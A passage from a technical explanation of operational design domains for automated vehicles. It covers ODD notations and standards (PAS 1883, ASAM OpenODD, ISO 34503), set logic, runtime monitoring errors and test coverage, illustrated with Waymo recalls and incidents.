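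which is correct. In the other, the final line allows speeds up to 40 km/h "except when" there is heavy fog. Taken literally, it bars the vehicle from driving in heavy fog at any speed. A human reader would see what the writer meant, whereas a program would keep the vehicle parked.

### Why a checklist cannot express dependence

The annex to PAS 1883 presents one ODD first as a table of mostly yes-or-no answers and then as a list of sentences. Khastgir warns that a table may fail to capture dependence between attributes, and the sentences end with an exception that the table lacks, which forbids motorways in rainfall. With two kinds of road and two kinds of weather, the developer wants this:

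| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Inside | Outside |
| A-road | Inside | Inside |

With a checklist, the developer answers yes or no for each attribute separately. To include A-roads in rain and motorways in the dry, the developer has to answer yes to motorways, A-roads, dry weather and rain. Those four answers also allow motorways in rain. Answering no to rain would exclude A-roads in rain, and answering no to motorways would exclude dry motorways, so no set of answers produces the table above.

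A checklist can describe only a product S₁ × … × Sₙ, where Sᵢ is the set of permitted values of attribute i. If a product contains (motorway, dry) and (A-road, rain), it must also contain (motorway, rain). A checklist therefore cannot express an ODD that includes the first two combinations but excludes the third.

Adding a checklist row for each combination of attributes, such as "motorway in rain", becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A textual rule needs lines only for the dependences that exist between attributes.

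### What inheritance commits a developer to

PAS 1883 lets developers write an ODD at whatever level of detail they choose. But Khastgir adds that anyone who uses a higher-level attribute must comply with all its sub-attributes, including those not listed in the ODD.

A short ODD can cover far more than a long one, because an attribute allowed without limits includes everything under it. If the developer of a shuttle allows "rainfall" and gives no limit, the ODD includes every one of Khastgir's bands, including cloudbursts. The condition on the rainfall rate is r ≥ 0, with no upper limit, so the safety case needs evidence for all of that rain, even if the developer meant only drizzle. Allowing "junctions" similarly commits the developer to all fifteen kinds in the taxonomy, which counts roundabouts with and without signals separately.

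Exclusions pass down the tree in the same way, which is convenient but can make two lines conflict. If a developer excludes junctions and then allows T-junctions, one program might apply the exclusion and another might apply the more specific line. ASAM's concept paper makes the writer responsible for avoiding such conflicts. Fixing the order of precedence in the format is safer, because a developer can then write "no junctions except T-junctions" as a single rule that has the same meaning in every program.

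### Attributes that an ODD does not mention

No developer writes a line for every attribute in a taxonomy, so the format needs a default. In restrictive mode, attributes that the ODD does not mention are outside it. In permissive mode, they are inside it if they are in the taxonomy. ASAM sets out the cases in a table, which comes to this:

| Status of a condition | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
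|---|---|---|
| A statement in the ODD names it | The statement decides | The statement decides |
| In the taxonomy, but no statement names it | Outside | Inside |
| Not in the taxonomy, and no statement names it | Outside | Outside |
| Added to the taxonomy later, and still no statement names it | Outside | Inside |

The mode matters most when the ODD is short. A blank ODD allows nothing in restrictive mode and the entire taxonomy in permissive mode. With one of ASAM's sample taxonomies, a blank permissive ODD would allow lanes 1.5 m wide, which few ordinary cars could use. ASAM therefore recommends stating numeric limits in both modes.

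The last row of the table is the most troublesome. In ASAM's example, a taxonomy divides rainfall into low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. One developer might write a restrictive ODD that allows only low and medium rainfall, while another writes a permissive ODD that excludes only thunderstorms. If a committee later adds "cloudburst" to the taxonomy and both developers load the new version without changing their own files, the restrictive ODD still returns false for a cloudburst, but the permissive ODD now returns true. The second developer's ODD then includes cloudbursts even though the developer has run no new tests and made no decision about them. The developer could not have excluded cloudbursts in advance because the taxonomy had no entry for them.

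A developer can guard against this by tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy and comparing the results under both versions before switching to another. Numeric limits also help, because an ODD that requires rainfall below 10 mm/h excludes a cloudburst whatever its label in the taxonomy.

However, inheritance makes restrictive mode less protective than the table suggests. If the first developer had allowed "rainfall" instead of low and medium rainfall, Khastgir's rule would extend that permission to every sub-attribute, which now includes "cloudburst". ASAM's table does not cover cases where the ODD allows a parent attribute but does not mention the sub-attribute. Developers who want the protection have to name the narrow attributes or set a limit.

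ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall setting, citing an argument from the British MUSICC project, which built a catalogue of test scenarios. Reality contains conditions that no taxonomy lists, and a restrictive ODD clearly excludes them. This fits SAE International's definition, since a developer is unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something nobody foresaw. Permissive mode is useful mainly for wide ODDs, where listing the exceptions is shorter. The argument for restrictive mode seems right, at least for safety. However, f has no input for a condition missing from the taxonomy, so it cannot return false because of that condition.

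According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the ODD concept to farm machinery, OpenODD lets developers apply either mode to the whole ODD or to individual attributes.

Default values can bring permissive mode back unnoticed. Skoglund and colleagues describe their ODD as restrictive because developers must specify its parameters, but they point out that defaults could imitate a permissive one. Their template still supplies some values, including a lane width, unless the developer overrides them. It has no default for direction of travel, so the developer must choose left or right. Skoglund and colleagues sensibly recommend setting safety-critical values explicitly, and their exported file at least lists every value, including the defaults, for a reviewer to see.

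PAS 1883 has no modes, but the example with the motorway exception in its annex shows why an ODD needs one. No line in the example allows rain, so in restrictive mode rain is always outside the ODD and the exception is redundant. The exception makes sense only if rain was meant to be allowed by default. The example also allows motorways but never mentions slip roads. In restrictive mode, the vehicle would therefore leave its ODD whenever it left the motorway. In permissive mode, it could use the slip roads, but it could also drive on ice and through volcanic ash. The example needs more lines to produce a sensible ODD in either mode.

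### The Capri shuttle's two versions

The Capri shuttle's ODD also appears as both a checklist and text, but the two differ. The checklist permits standing water and snow on the ground at "small depths only". The text lists both as permitted surface conditions, alongside mirage and wet road, without a depth limit. Khastgir presents the text without commenting on the missing limit.

If 20 cm of water has collected in a dip in the path and all other conditions are fine, the shuttle is inside its ODD according to the text, because under the inheritance rule, standing water without a limit includes any depth. According to the checklist, the shuttle is presumably outside. The checklist's ban on flooding does not establish which is right, because PAS 1883 distinguishes floods from standing water by how the water got there, not by depth.

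The checklist is the safer version, but it is not a usable rule either. One engineer might take "small" to mean 2 cm and another 5 cm, so f could return different answers for the same puddle. Both versions should therefore include a parameter for each condition, such as a maximum depth of standing water in millimetres.

The text also omits all the checklist's prohibitions, which cover ice, floods, potholes, ruts and loose surfaces, and lists only what the developers allow. The two versions agree on these points in restrictive mode, but in permissive mode the text would allow the shuttle onto ice. The text allows "vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorized agents", so in restrictive mode a park maintenance van would, oddly, take the shuttle outside its ODD. Perhaps the developers intended this for an off-road trial, but the text doesn't make that clear.

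### Combining two ODDs

Because an ODD is a set of assignments, developers can combine ODDs with the ordinary operations on sets. For two ODDs with membership functions f and g:

| Operation | Membership function | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | f and g | Apply several sets of restrictions at once |
| Union | f or g | Describe everything that at least one of two ODDs includes |
| Difference | f and not g | Find what one ODD includes and the other does not |

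Set difference is useful when an ODD changes. ASAM expects data analysts to need the scenarios that a new version adds or removes. Subtracting the old ODD from the new one gives the added conditions, for which the developer needs new evidence, and subtracting the new from the old gives the conditions the developer has dropped.

Union needs more care than it first appears to. ASAM combines a motorway ODD (speeds up to 130 km/h, sunshine only) with an urban one (speeds up to 50 km/h, sunshine or rain). The correct union is

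(motorway and v ≤ 130 and sunny) or (urban and v ≤ 50 and (sunny or rainy)).

A program that merged each attribute of the two separately would allow both road types, speeds up to 130 km/h, and sunshine or rain. The vehicle could then drive through town at 130 km/h or use motorways in rain. This is the checklist problem again, since the union of two boxes is usually not a box. ASAM avoids this by attaching each speed limit, and the permission for rain, to its own road type.

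The word "union" can mislead. In another example, ASAM combines three weather ODDs into one that should respect all three. The first forbids storms, the second allows no more than light rain, and the third forbids snow. ASAM's query-style notation correctly joins them with "and". In a comment on the other notation, ASAM suggests that a union would also work because the restrictions do not overlap. A union of the three lists of restrictions would work, since it produces the intersection of the ODDs they describe. But it would be dangerous to take the union of the ODDs themselves, as sets of situations, because a situation would then need to satisfy only one of them. A snowstorm with no rain would be allowed because it satisfies the rain ODD.

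### A vehicle's ODD against a city's

To find out whether a vehicle suits a city, ASAM compares two small ODDs. The city's is strictly a target operational domain.

| Attribute | City | Vehicle | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Low, medium, high | Low, medium | High density |
| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain | Fog and snow |
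| Speed | Traffic at up to 60 km/h | Own speed up to 50 km/h | None, if it copes with traffic at 60 |
| Roads | Urban roads, motorway entries and exits | Urban roads | Entries and exits |

ASAM concludes that the vehicle is not fully capable of operating in the city and so may not enter it in automated mode, citing the first three mismatches as reasons. The city's ODD also includes motorway entries and exits, but ASAM's combined diagram and list of differences omit them. Such omissions are easy to make when people compare trees by eye, and this one does not change the conclusion.

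The vehicle can handle lorries and the city has none, so the unused ability does not count against it. Speed would become a mismatch under a different law. ASAM notes that some countries allow only vehicles capable of at least 60 km/h on certain highways. This vehicle would be illegal on those highways, however well it coped with faster traffic.

The comparison also depends on whether each category is in restrictive or permissive mode, which neither ODD specifies. ASAM treats weather as restrictive, so fog is outside the vehicle's ODD because the ODD does not mention it. Road users are treated as permissive, so pedestrians are inside because the ODD excludes only cyclists. If weather in the vehicle's ODD were permissive too, the comparison would no longer show a mismatch in fog and snow, even though the vehicle's ability to drive in them would be unchanged.

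"May not enter" is the right conclusion for unrestricted use of the whole city, but the mismatches alone don't rule out limited use. The overlap between the two ODDs includes urban roads in sunshine, with medium traffic and no cyclists. A city that could keep cyclists off one street might run a limited service there.

### A small ODD in YAML

The notations in ASAM's concept paper were proposals. In the published standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, an ODD consists of modular rules that include or exclude conditions. Cognisarc's *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* presents an editor for writing ODDs that follow the standard. According to *Define an ODD Module*, a user names a module and adds "include" or "exclude" sections, each joined by AND or OR. Each condition has an attribute from the taxonomy, an expression and, where needed, a unit. One module can contain another.

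The example below uses Rafie and colleagues' YAML notation, which has the same structure. They have not yet fully aligned it with the published standard, so an OpenODD 1.0.0 program may need different keywords. The shuttle may operate by day, on minor roads in no more than light rain and in shared spaces only when it is dry.

```yaml
supported_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - minor_road
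      - shared_space
    illuminance: > 2000 lx
    rainfall_rate: < 2.5 mm/h

shared_space_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type:
      - shared_space
    rainfall_rate: > 0 mm/h

shuttle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - supported_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - shared_space_in_rain
```

Within a module, all the conditions must hold, while the values in a list are alternatives. The last module takes the supported conditions and removes the excluded ones. Exclusion therefore wins, and the membership function is

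f = supported_conditions and not shared_space_in_rain.

The shuttle is inside its ODD on a minor road with rain at 1 mm/h and 5,000 lux of daylight. In a shared space with the same rain and light, the first and second modules are both true, so f is false and the shuttle is outside its ODD.

Rafie and colleagues' tool passes such a formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make it true. Given only the ODD, the solver can detect a contradiction, such as a module that requires rain both above 5 mm/h and below 2 mm/h. Given the COD as well, it tests whether the two can be true together. In their parking example, the space is long enough and on a curve, as the ODD requires, but it is snow-covered and on the hard shoulder, which the ODD excludes, so the solver correctly rejects it. This result depends on the user selecting the top-level module. If the user selects only the module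 of supported conditions, the solver accepts the same space.

Missing values are a subtler problem. If the description of the parking space left out the surface, the solver would accept it, because some surface (a dry one, say) would satisfy the ODD. This result shows only that the vehicle could be inside its ODD, but a safety check must establish that it is. To do that, a developer can have the solver search for values that match the COD but violate the ODD. The vehicle is certainly inside only if no such values exist.

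Rafie and colleagues checked their translations against expected results in 145 unit tests. They also found that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, testing up to 5,000 situations with an ODD of 1,000 variables. These results are good evidence that a program can apply an ODD mechanically, but they don't show whether the developer chose the right limits.

ISO 34503 is the better starting point for people. It uses a format that ASAM describes as structured natural language, and BSI's 2025 guidance covers the grammar of its sentences. The 2020 annex still illustrates the idea, but its form is not a good model for developers.

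### Whether the boundary should be sharp

A camera's view worsens gradually as rain gets heavier, so it is almost the same at 2.4 mm/h as at 2.6 mm/h. A limit of 2.5 mm/h nevertheless places the first inside the ODD and the second outside. Critics can fairly object that such a sharp boundary misdescribes a gradual loss of performance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes ODDs as necessarily approximations of real conditions, and extensive mathematical representations of them as a subject of ongoing research.

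The usual argument for a binary rule is that, at any moment, an ADS must either keep driving or start to hand over or stop. ASAM therefore wants the language to classify even uncertain or "fuzzy" situations as inside or outside, so that the vehicle has a clear boundary at which to begin its fallback. The concept paper also provides for statements of probability and uncertainty, but makes them optional.

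This reply is correct about the decision, but the objection still holds as a warning about how to read an ODD. The boundary is not evidence that the system performs equally well everywhere inside it. A shuttle driving in rain at 2.4 mm/h may be close to the worst conditions its developer will accept. A careful developer sets the limit somewhat before the point where performance becomes unacceptable.

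A binary rule can also follow a gradual change if it combines two attributes. Let g(r) be the highest speed at which the vehicle can still stop within the distance its sensors cover in rain of rate r. The condition

v ≤ g(r)

is true or false for every pair of values, yet the permitted speed falls smoothly as the rain gets heavier. Khastgir's 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain is the same idea with a single step. ASAM proposed letting an ODD call external functions, with the example of a vehicle that must stay below 95% of whatever speed limit a function returns, so a format could support a curve like g. The developer would have to measure how performance declines across the whole range of rain, which is a good deal more work than defending one number.

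## Conditions the list leaves out, and how a vehicle notices that it has left its domain

A rule for what is inside an ODD can use only the attributes in its taxonomy. Vehicles also encounter things the taxonomies do not mention, such as a street festival or a low-flying aircraft. A developer can still call an ODD complete, provided "complete" has a limited meaning.

### Complete relative to a taxonomy

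ASAM distinguishes the completeness of an ODD description from the completeness of its taxonomy. A description is complete if it places every attribute in the taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD. ASAM expects this of every ODD, and a program can check it leaf by leaf. The taxonomy itself can never be complete, because roads are an "open context" in which nobody can specify every aspect beforehand. ISO takes the same view of ODD definitions in practice.

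A claim of completeness therefore needs a reference, such as a named edition of a taxonomy. Restrictive and permissive modes both settle the status of every attribute the developer leaves out, so even a blank file is complete relative to any taxonomy. This kind of completeness removes ambiguity, but it is not evidence that the developer considered a particular condition, such as volcanic ash.

Comparing PAS 1883 with an independent list is a harder test. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) drew on their experience of autonomous-vehicle projects to list what a developer needs to validate. Their list covers the ODD, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and fault management. Several of its factors have no entry in PAS 1883, including the customs by which drivers negotiate with one another, the age of map data and the time a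 remote operator takes to intervene. PAS 1883 includes volcanic ash, which Koopman and Fratrik do not mention. Comparing the two lists can reveal gaps in each but not a condition that both omit, and Koopman and Fratrik call their own list "almost certainly incomplete".

They also argue that developers must either declare each combination of factors from all four areas out of scope or make sure the vehicle can handle it. With only 20 factors in each area, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. Even unlikely combinations matter for a large fleet, because it makes so many trips. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo provides more than half a million robotaxi trips a week. Something that happens on one trip in a million would happen to that fleet about once every two weeks.

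### From an incomplete list to a safe stop

ISO and ASAM both argue from the incompleteness of ODDs to a requirement on the vehicle. The argument has four steps:

1. No practical ODD definition covers everything that occurs where a vehicle drives.
2. The vehicle will therefore meet conditions that its ODD does not mention.
3. The ODD therefore needs an objective boundary, so that different readers and programs agree on which side a situation falls.
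4. The ADS must detect when it crosses that boundary and carry out a fallback manoeuvre.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The move from the third to the fourth is the problem, because an objective boundary helps a vehicle detect only the conditions that the ODD names. If the ODD limits rain to 10 mm/h and a sensor measures 12 mm/h, a program can detect that the vehicle is outside the ODD. The program has no such comparison to make for an unlisted condition.

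Suppose a shuttle approaches a junction with working traffic lights on a dry, bright afternoon, and a pedestrian is standing in the road. In a second case, the pedestrian is a police officer waving traffic through a red light. PAS 1883 has entries for pedestrians, signs and police vehicles, but none for a person directing traffic. Every attribute has the same value in both cases, so f returns "true" in both, even if the developer never designed the shuttle to follow hand signals. Restrictive mode formally places the officer's signals outside the ODD, but the shuttle can't act on that exclusion unless it detects the signals.

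A vehicle can sometimes notice an unlisted condition indirectly. A swarm of insects on the windscreen may register as poor visibility, which the ODD does limit. Remote staff or the police may also spot a problem and stop the vehicle. Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which is software that flags sensor data unlike its training data. All of these help, but a well-drawn ODD guarantees none of them. The standards' argument therefore depends on the further premise that the vehicle has some general means of recognising trouble, and a safety case has to support that premise separately.

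A deeper objection to the fourth step comes from Ryan and McDermid (2024), who argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe an ODD in terms of roads and weather, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. The conditions in which the network works may therefore have quite different limits. In their example, an image-recognition network labels street art on a building as a bus. A developer should not assume that conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog and rain, are the ones that are difficult for the network.

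This matters for monitoring because the network often supplies the attribute values. If it detects a bus where there is only paint, the program evaluates f correctly but with the wrong values. Ryan and McDermid propose examining trained networks to find out where they work, then using the results to design better detectors. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they say they do not know how feasible the idea is. It would supplement the ODD rather than replace it, because a city council can compare its streets with a list of road types but could not use a description of a network's internal representations.

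### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera may work exactly as its manufacturer intended, for example, and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented:

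| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the shuttle waits for a crossing cyclist | Tests show that low sun hides pedestrians at one junction |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a marching band, but the shuttle would wait | Nobody has considered a marching band, and the shuttle would drive on |

Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They can redesign the system to handle a known hazard, or exclude the relevant conditions from the ODD. Before they can do either for an unknown hazard, they have to find it through analysis, testing or experience on the road.

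Unlisted conditions cause some unknown hazards, but a perfect taxonomy would not remove the others. Hazards can also arise from a particular sequence of events in ordinary conditions, as in Waymo's trouble with school buses, and an ODD does not describe sequences of events.

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, which include flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

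Waymo had designed its vehicles not to hold up priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

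PAS 1883 has entries for school zones and for special vehicles such as ambulances, but none for a school bus with its stop arm extended. The missing entry did no harm here, because the vehicles had recognised the buses and stopped; the fault was in their behaviour. In ISO 21448's terms, the conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way was an unknown hazardous scenario until the engineers identified it in the autumn.

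*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus in clear weather, in daylight and on a dry road. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The account is preliminary, but on these facts the main problem was that a person had supplied a wrong value for the description of the vehicle's surroundings.

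In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The incident in Austin suggests that at least some of the later violations had causes the update was not meant to address.

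### Floods, road works and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads.

PAS 1883 includes flooded roadways, and the vehicle detected the flooding but responded wrongly. The taxonomy could still be more helpful. The recall report refers to an "untraversable flooded lane", while the regulator's wording in the Los Angeles Times is "standing water", which PAS 1883 lists as a separate attribute. Neither entry specifies a depth, which largely determines whether a car can get through.

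Waymo's first response, on the day of the incident, was to stop its vehicles from operating at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. In effect, it narrowed the ODD while its engineers worked on the software. Such a limit relies on predicting where and when roads may flood, so that fewer vehicles reach the water and have to judge it.

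PAS 1883 also includes road works. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April in which its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the Bay Area vehicles may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or their software may have given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

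If a vehicle's sensors and software miss a construction zone, the vehicle cannot detect that it has left its ODD, even if the ODD lists construction zones as excluded. The zones in Phoenix were planned in advance, however, so data from outside the vehicle could have revealed them. Waymo's remedy included new software and better advance identification of planned zones.

The problem continued after the remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of such incidents. Waymo then halted freeway operations across the United States and issued another recall over closed freeway lanes.

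On the same day, Waymo issued a recall over junctions where a person directs traffic, a condition that PAS 1883 lacks. The omission is defensible, because hand signals are an actor's behaviour and so belong in a scenario. But a developer could equally treat "junction under manual control" as a condition, as PAS 1883 does with a roundabout with signals. In one collision, a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The vehicle had evidently recognised the directions, so even here a new entry in the taxonomy would probably not have prevented the collision.

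### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

PAS 1883 covers traffic lights but has no entry for lights without power. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that it had nevertheless designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. During one widespread outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. But the vehicles sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, and with so many signals out at once, these requests formed a backlog. Some vehicles waited long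 enough to add to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many vehicles stalled or how long they waited, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings.

The vehicles could handle each junction on its own, but too many of them requested help at the same time. A description of any one vehicle's surroundings does not include the number of simultaneous requests. Koopman and Fratrik came closer to covering this in 2019 by listing delay in an operator's response and the supervision of several vehicles by one operator. They also warned that individually harmless factors may be dangerous in combination.

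| Event | Closest entry in PAS 1883 | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Special vehicles | Behaviour: vehicles set off too early |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Special vehicles | Recognition: a remote agent gave a wrong answer |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Flooded roadways | Behaviour: the vehicle slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway works, April and May 2026 | Road works | Recognition, behaviour or both |
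| Officer directing traffic | None | Behaviour after the officer was obstructed |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Signs and signals, but not loss of power | Capacity of the remote staff |

A longer list of attributes would have done little to prevent any of these failures, which is some reason to spend more effort on recognition and behaviour than on refining a taxonomy. But the events all come from one experienced company, and most became public because the vehicles visibly broke a traffic rule, so they cannot show how often vehicles drive through unlisted conditions without anyone noticing.

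### Checking the ODD while driving

Both ISO and Khastgir exclude requirements for monitoring ODD attributes from their scope. Khastgir still requires the ADS to monitor itself and the ODD attributes as it drives, and allows a safety operator or dispatcher to monitor the attributes during trials. A developer therefore learns that monitoring is necessary, but not how accurate or fast it has to be.

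The vehicle estimates its current operational domain (COD) as x̂, and a program evaluates f(x̂). This check is simple in principle, but the values are hard to obtain.

| Attribute | Where a value can come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | The vehicle's own sensors | Few in normal operation |
| School zone, region | Satellite positioning and a map | The map may be out of date |
| Planned road works | Data from the road authority, and signs | Dates and layouts change |
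| Rainfall rate | Rain gauge or weather radar | Averages hide short, local peaks |
| Flooded road | Cameras and other sensors nearby, weather data further ahead | Depth is hard to judge |
| Snowfall | Visibility as a person would judge it | There may be nobody on board to judge |

Grading snow by human sight suits a trial with a safety driver. A driverless vehicle needs a substitute, such as the distance at which its camera can recognise known objects, and the developer has to show that this measurement agrees with the human grading. The measurement can still mislead, because mud on the lens may look much like snow in the air.

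Data from outside the vehicle can fill some gaps. Khastgir notes that off-board sensors may send a vehicle the values of certain attributes, in which case the quality and delay of the data become critical. ASAM describes a related use for machine-readable ODDs, in which the operator of a road network could warn a vehicle before it chooses a route that would probably take it outside its ODD.

### Two kinds of error

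With x as the true conditions and x̂ as the vehicle's estimate, a monitor can go wrong in two ways:

- It misses an exit when f(x) = false but f(x̂) = true. The vehicle keeps driving in conditions it was not designed for.
- It raises a false alarm when f(x) = true but f(x̂) = false. The vehicle stops or hands over for no reason.

Developers can usually reduce either missed ODD exits or unnecessary stops only by accepting more of the other. If the ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h, a monitor that reacts at 8 mm/h will miss fewer exits but will also stop the shuttle in rain it could handle.

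Even a good monitor can raise many false alarms. Suppose a shuttle spends 1% of its time outside its ODD, and the monitor is right 99% of the time both inside and outside. It correctly reports an exit 0.99 × 1% = 0.99% of the time and wrongly reports one 0.01 × 99% = 0.99% of the time. The shuttle is therefore still inside its ODD for half the time that the monitor reports an exit. If the shuttle is outside its ODD less often than this, most of the alarms are false, and remote staff may stop taking them seriously.

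Asking a human agent, as Waymo's vehicles do, gives the monitor a third option besides "inside" and "outside". This can reduce both errors if the agent understands the situation better than the software does. But the vehicle has to wait for a response, and the events in Austin and San Francisco illustrate that the agent may be mistaken or that too few agents may be available.

All of these errors concern attributes that the monitor checks. For an unlisted condition, f(x) itself may be true, so neither error rate includes the failure. A monitor could make no errors on its test data, and its developer might still not know how the vehicle would respond to the officer at the red light.

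### Detection delay

A correct answer may also come too late. Suppose a shuttle's rain limit is L and its monitor uses the average over the last T minutes. Rain starts suddenly at a constant rate R, which is above the limit. After t minutes the average is Rt/T, so it reaches the limit after

t = TL/R.

If the ODD limit is 10 mm/h and rain falls at 40 mm/h, a one-minute average reaches the limit after 15 seconds. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 125 m in that time, in rain four times as heavy as its ODD allows. An hourly average reaches the limit after 15 minutes, by which time the shuttle has travelled 7.5 km.

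Averaging the rate over a shorter period lets the shuttle react faster, but also makes it react to brief bursts of rain. If the rate hovers around 10 mm/h, the shuttle might stop and start repeatedly. Engineers often address this with two thresholds, so that the shuttle stops at 10 mm/h, for example, and sets off again only when the rate falls below 7 mm/h. Ryan and McDermid raise a similar point about learned components, asking whether a single brief exit from the domain, or even fairly frequent exits, may be tolerable.

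Some exits leave no time for averaging. At 40 mph, a vehicle covers about 18 m every second, so it may have only a few seconds between seeing floodwater and reaching it. The COD covers only the vehicle's immediate vicinity, so a program that checks only the COD will often detect an exit just as it happens. A Level 3 system needs more warning to give a person time to take over. Developers therefore also need to evaluate f for the conditions they expect further along the route. Khastgir allows for this by having the ADS respond to an "imminent change" in an attribute as well as to one that has already occurred.

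### When stopping is not enough

Once a vehicle detects that it has left its domain, a minimal risk manoeuvre is sensible if no other vehicles are stopping and there is somewhere to pull over. It is less suitable when many vehicles stop together, which is likely in shared conditions such as storms and power cuts. During the power cut in San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first. This may be difficult if the developer treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

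A developer can prepare for this by testing the fallback on a whole fleet as well as on one vehicle, and by withdrawing vehicles before a forecast storm. Waymo also decided to send its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks when junctions are most chaotic.

An immediate stop is also not always the safest response for a single vehicle. One that has strayed into a freeway construction zone may be among workers and machinery, with fast traffic behind it. According to NHTSA, the software Waymo installed in June 2026 made its vehicles slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, and gave remote staff more ability to assist. Slowing down does little harm if the vehicle is wrong about the zone, so it can act sooner than if its only choices were to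 carry on or stop.

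## What it means to cover an operational design domain with tests

An ODD with even one continuous attribute, such as rainfall, contains infinitely many situations, so no developer can test them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets a more modest first requirement, that test cases cover all the essential scenarios of the original design. To measure this, a developer turns the ODD into a finite list, usually by dividing each continuous attribute into ranges. Each combination of attribute values is a bin. Coverage is the share of a stated set of values or bins that the tests have reached, so the same tests can score 100% on one set and less than 1% on another.

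### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, but it sets no formula or minimum percentage for that comparison and has no clause devoted to coverage. Under a literal reading, a developer could comply even if the comparison showed that the tests cover very little. The standard's scope excludes basic test procedures for the attributes, although under a later clause developers are expected to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes in their own ODDs. The standard also treats all attributes as equally important, so it doesn't help testers decide where to begin.

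Two companion standards address coverage more directly. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation that concentrates on motorways, has a subclause on deriving test scenarios by covering "the relevant scenario space". Its informative annexes, which impose no requirements, discuss varying parameters, random testing within limits and whether a developer has enough traffic data. ISO 34505, published in June 2025, deals with what happens before, during and after a test. It lists "requirements" for comparing the executed test with the specified one and for checking that a simulation was valid, but only "recommendations" for coverage.

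Coverage also matters for type approval, the process by which an authority accepts a vehicle design before sale. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has developed a framework that combines simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) states that this framework requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately. The paper also mentions EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs type approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles and applies to four use cases. Its proposed metrics are meant to help developers argue that their scenarios are adequate, but it leaves suitable thresholds to future work.

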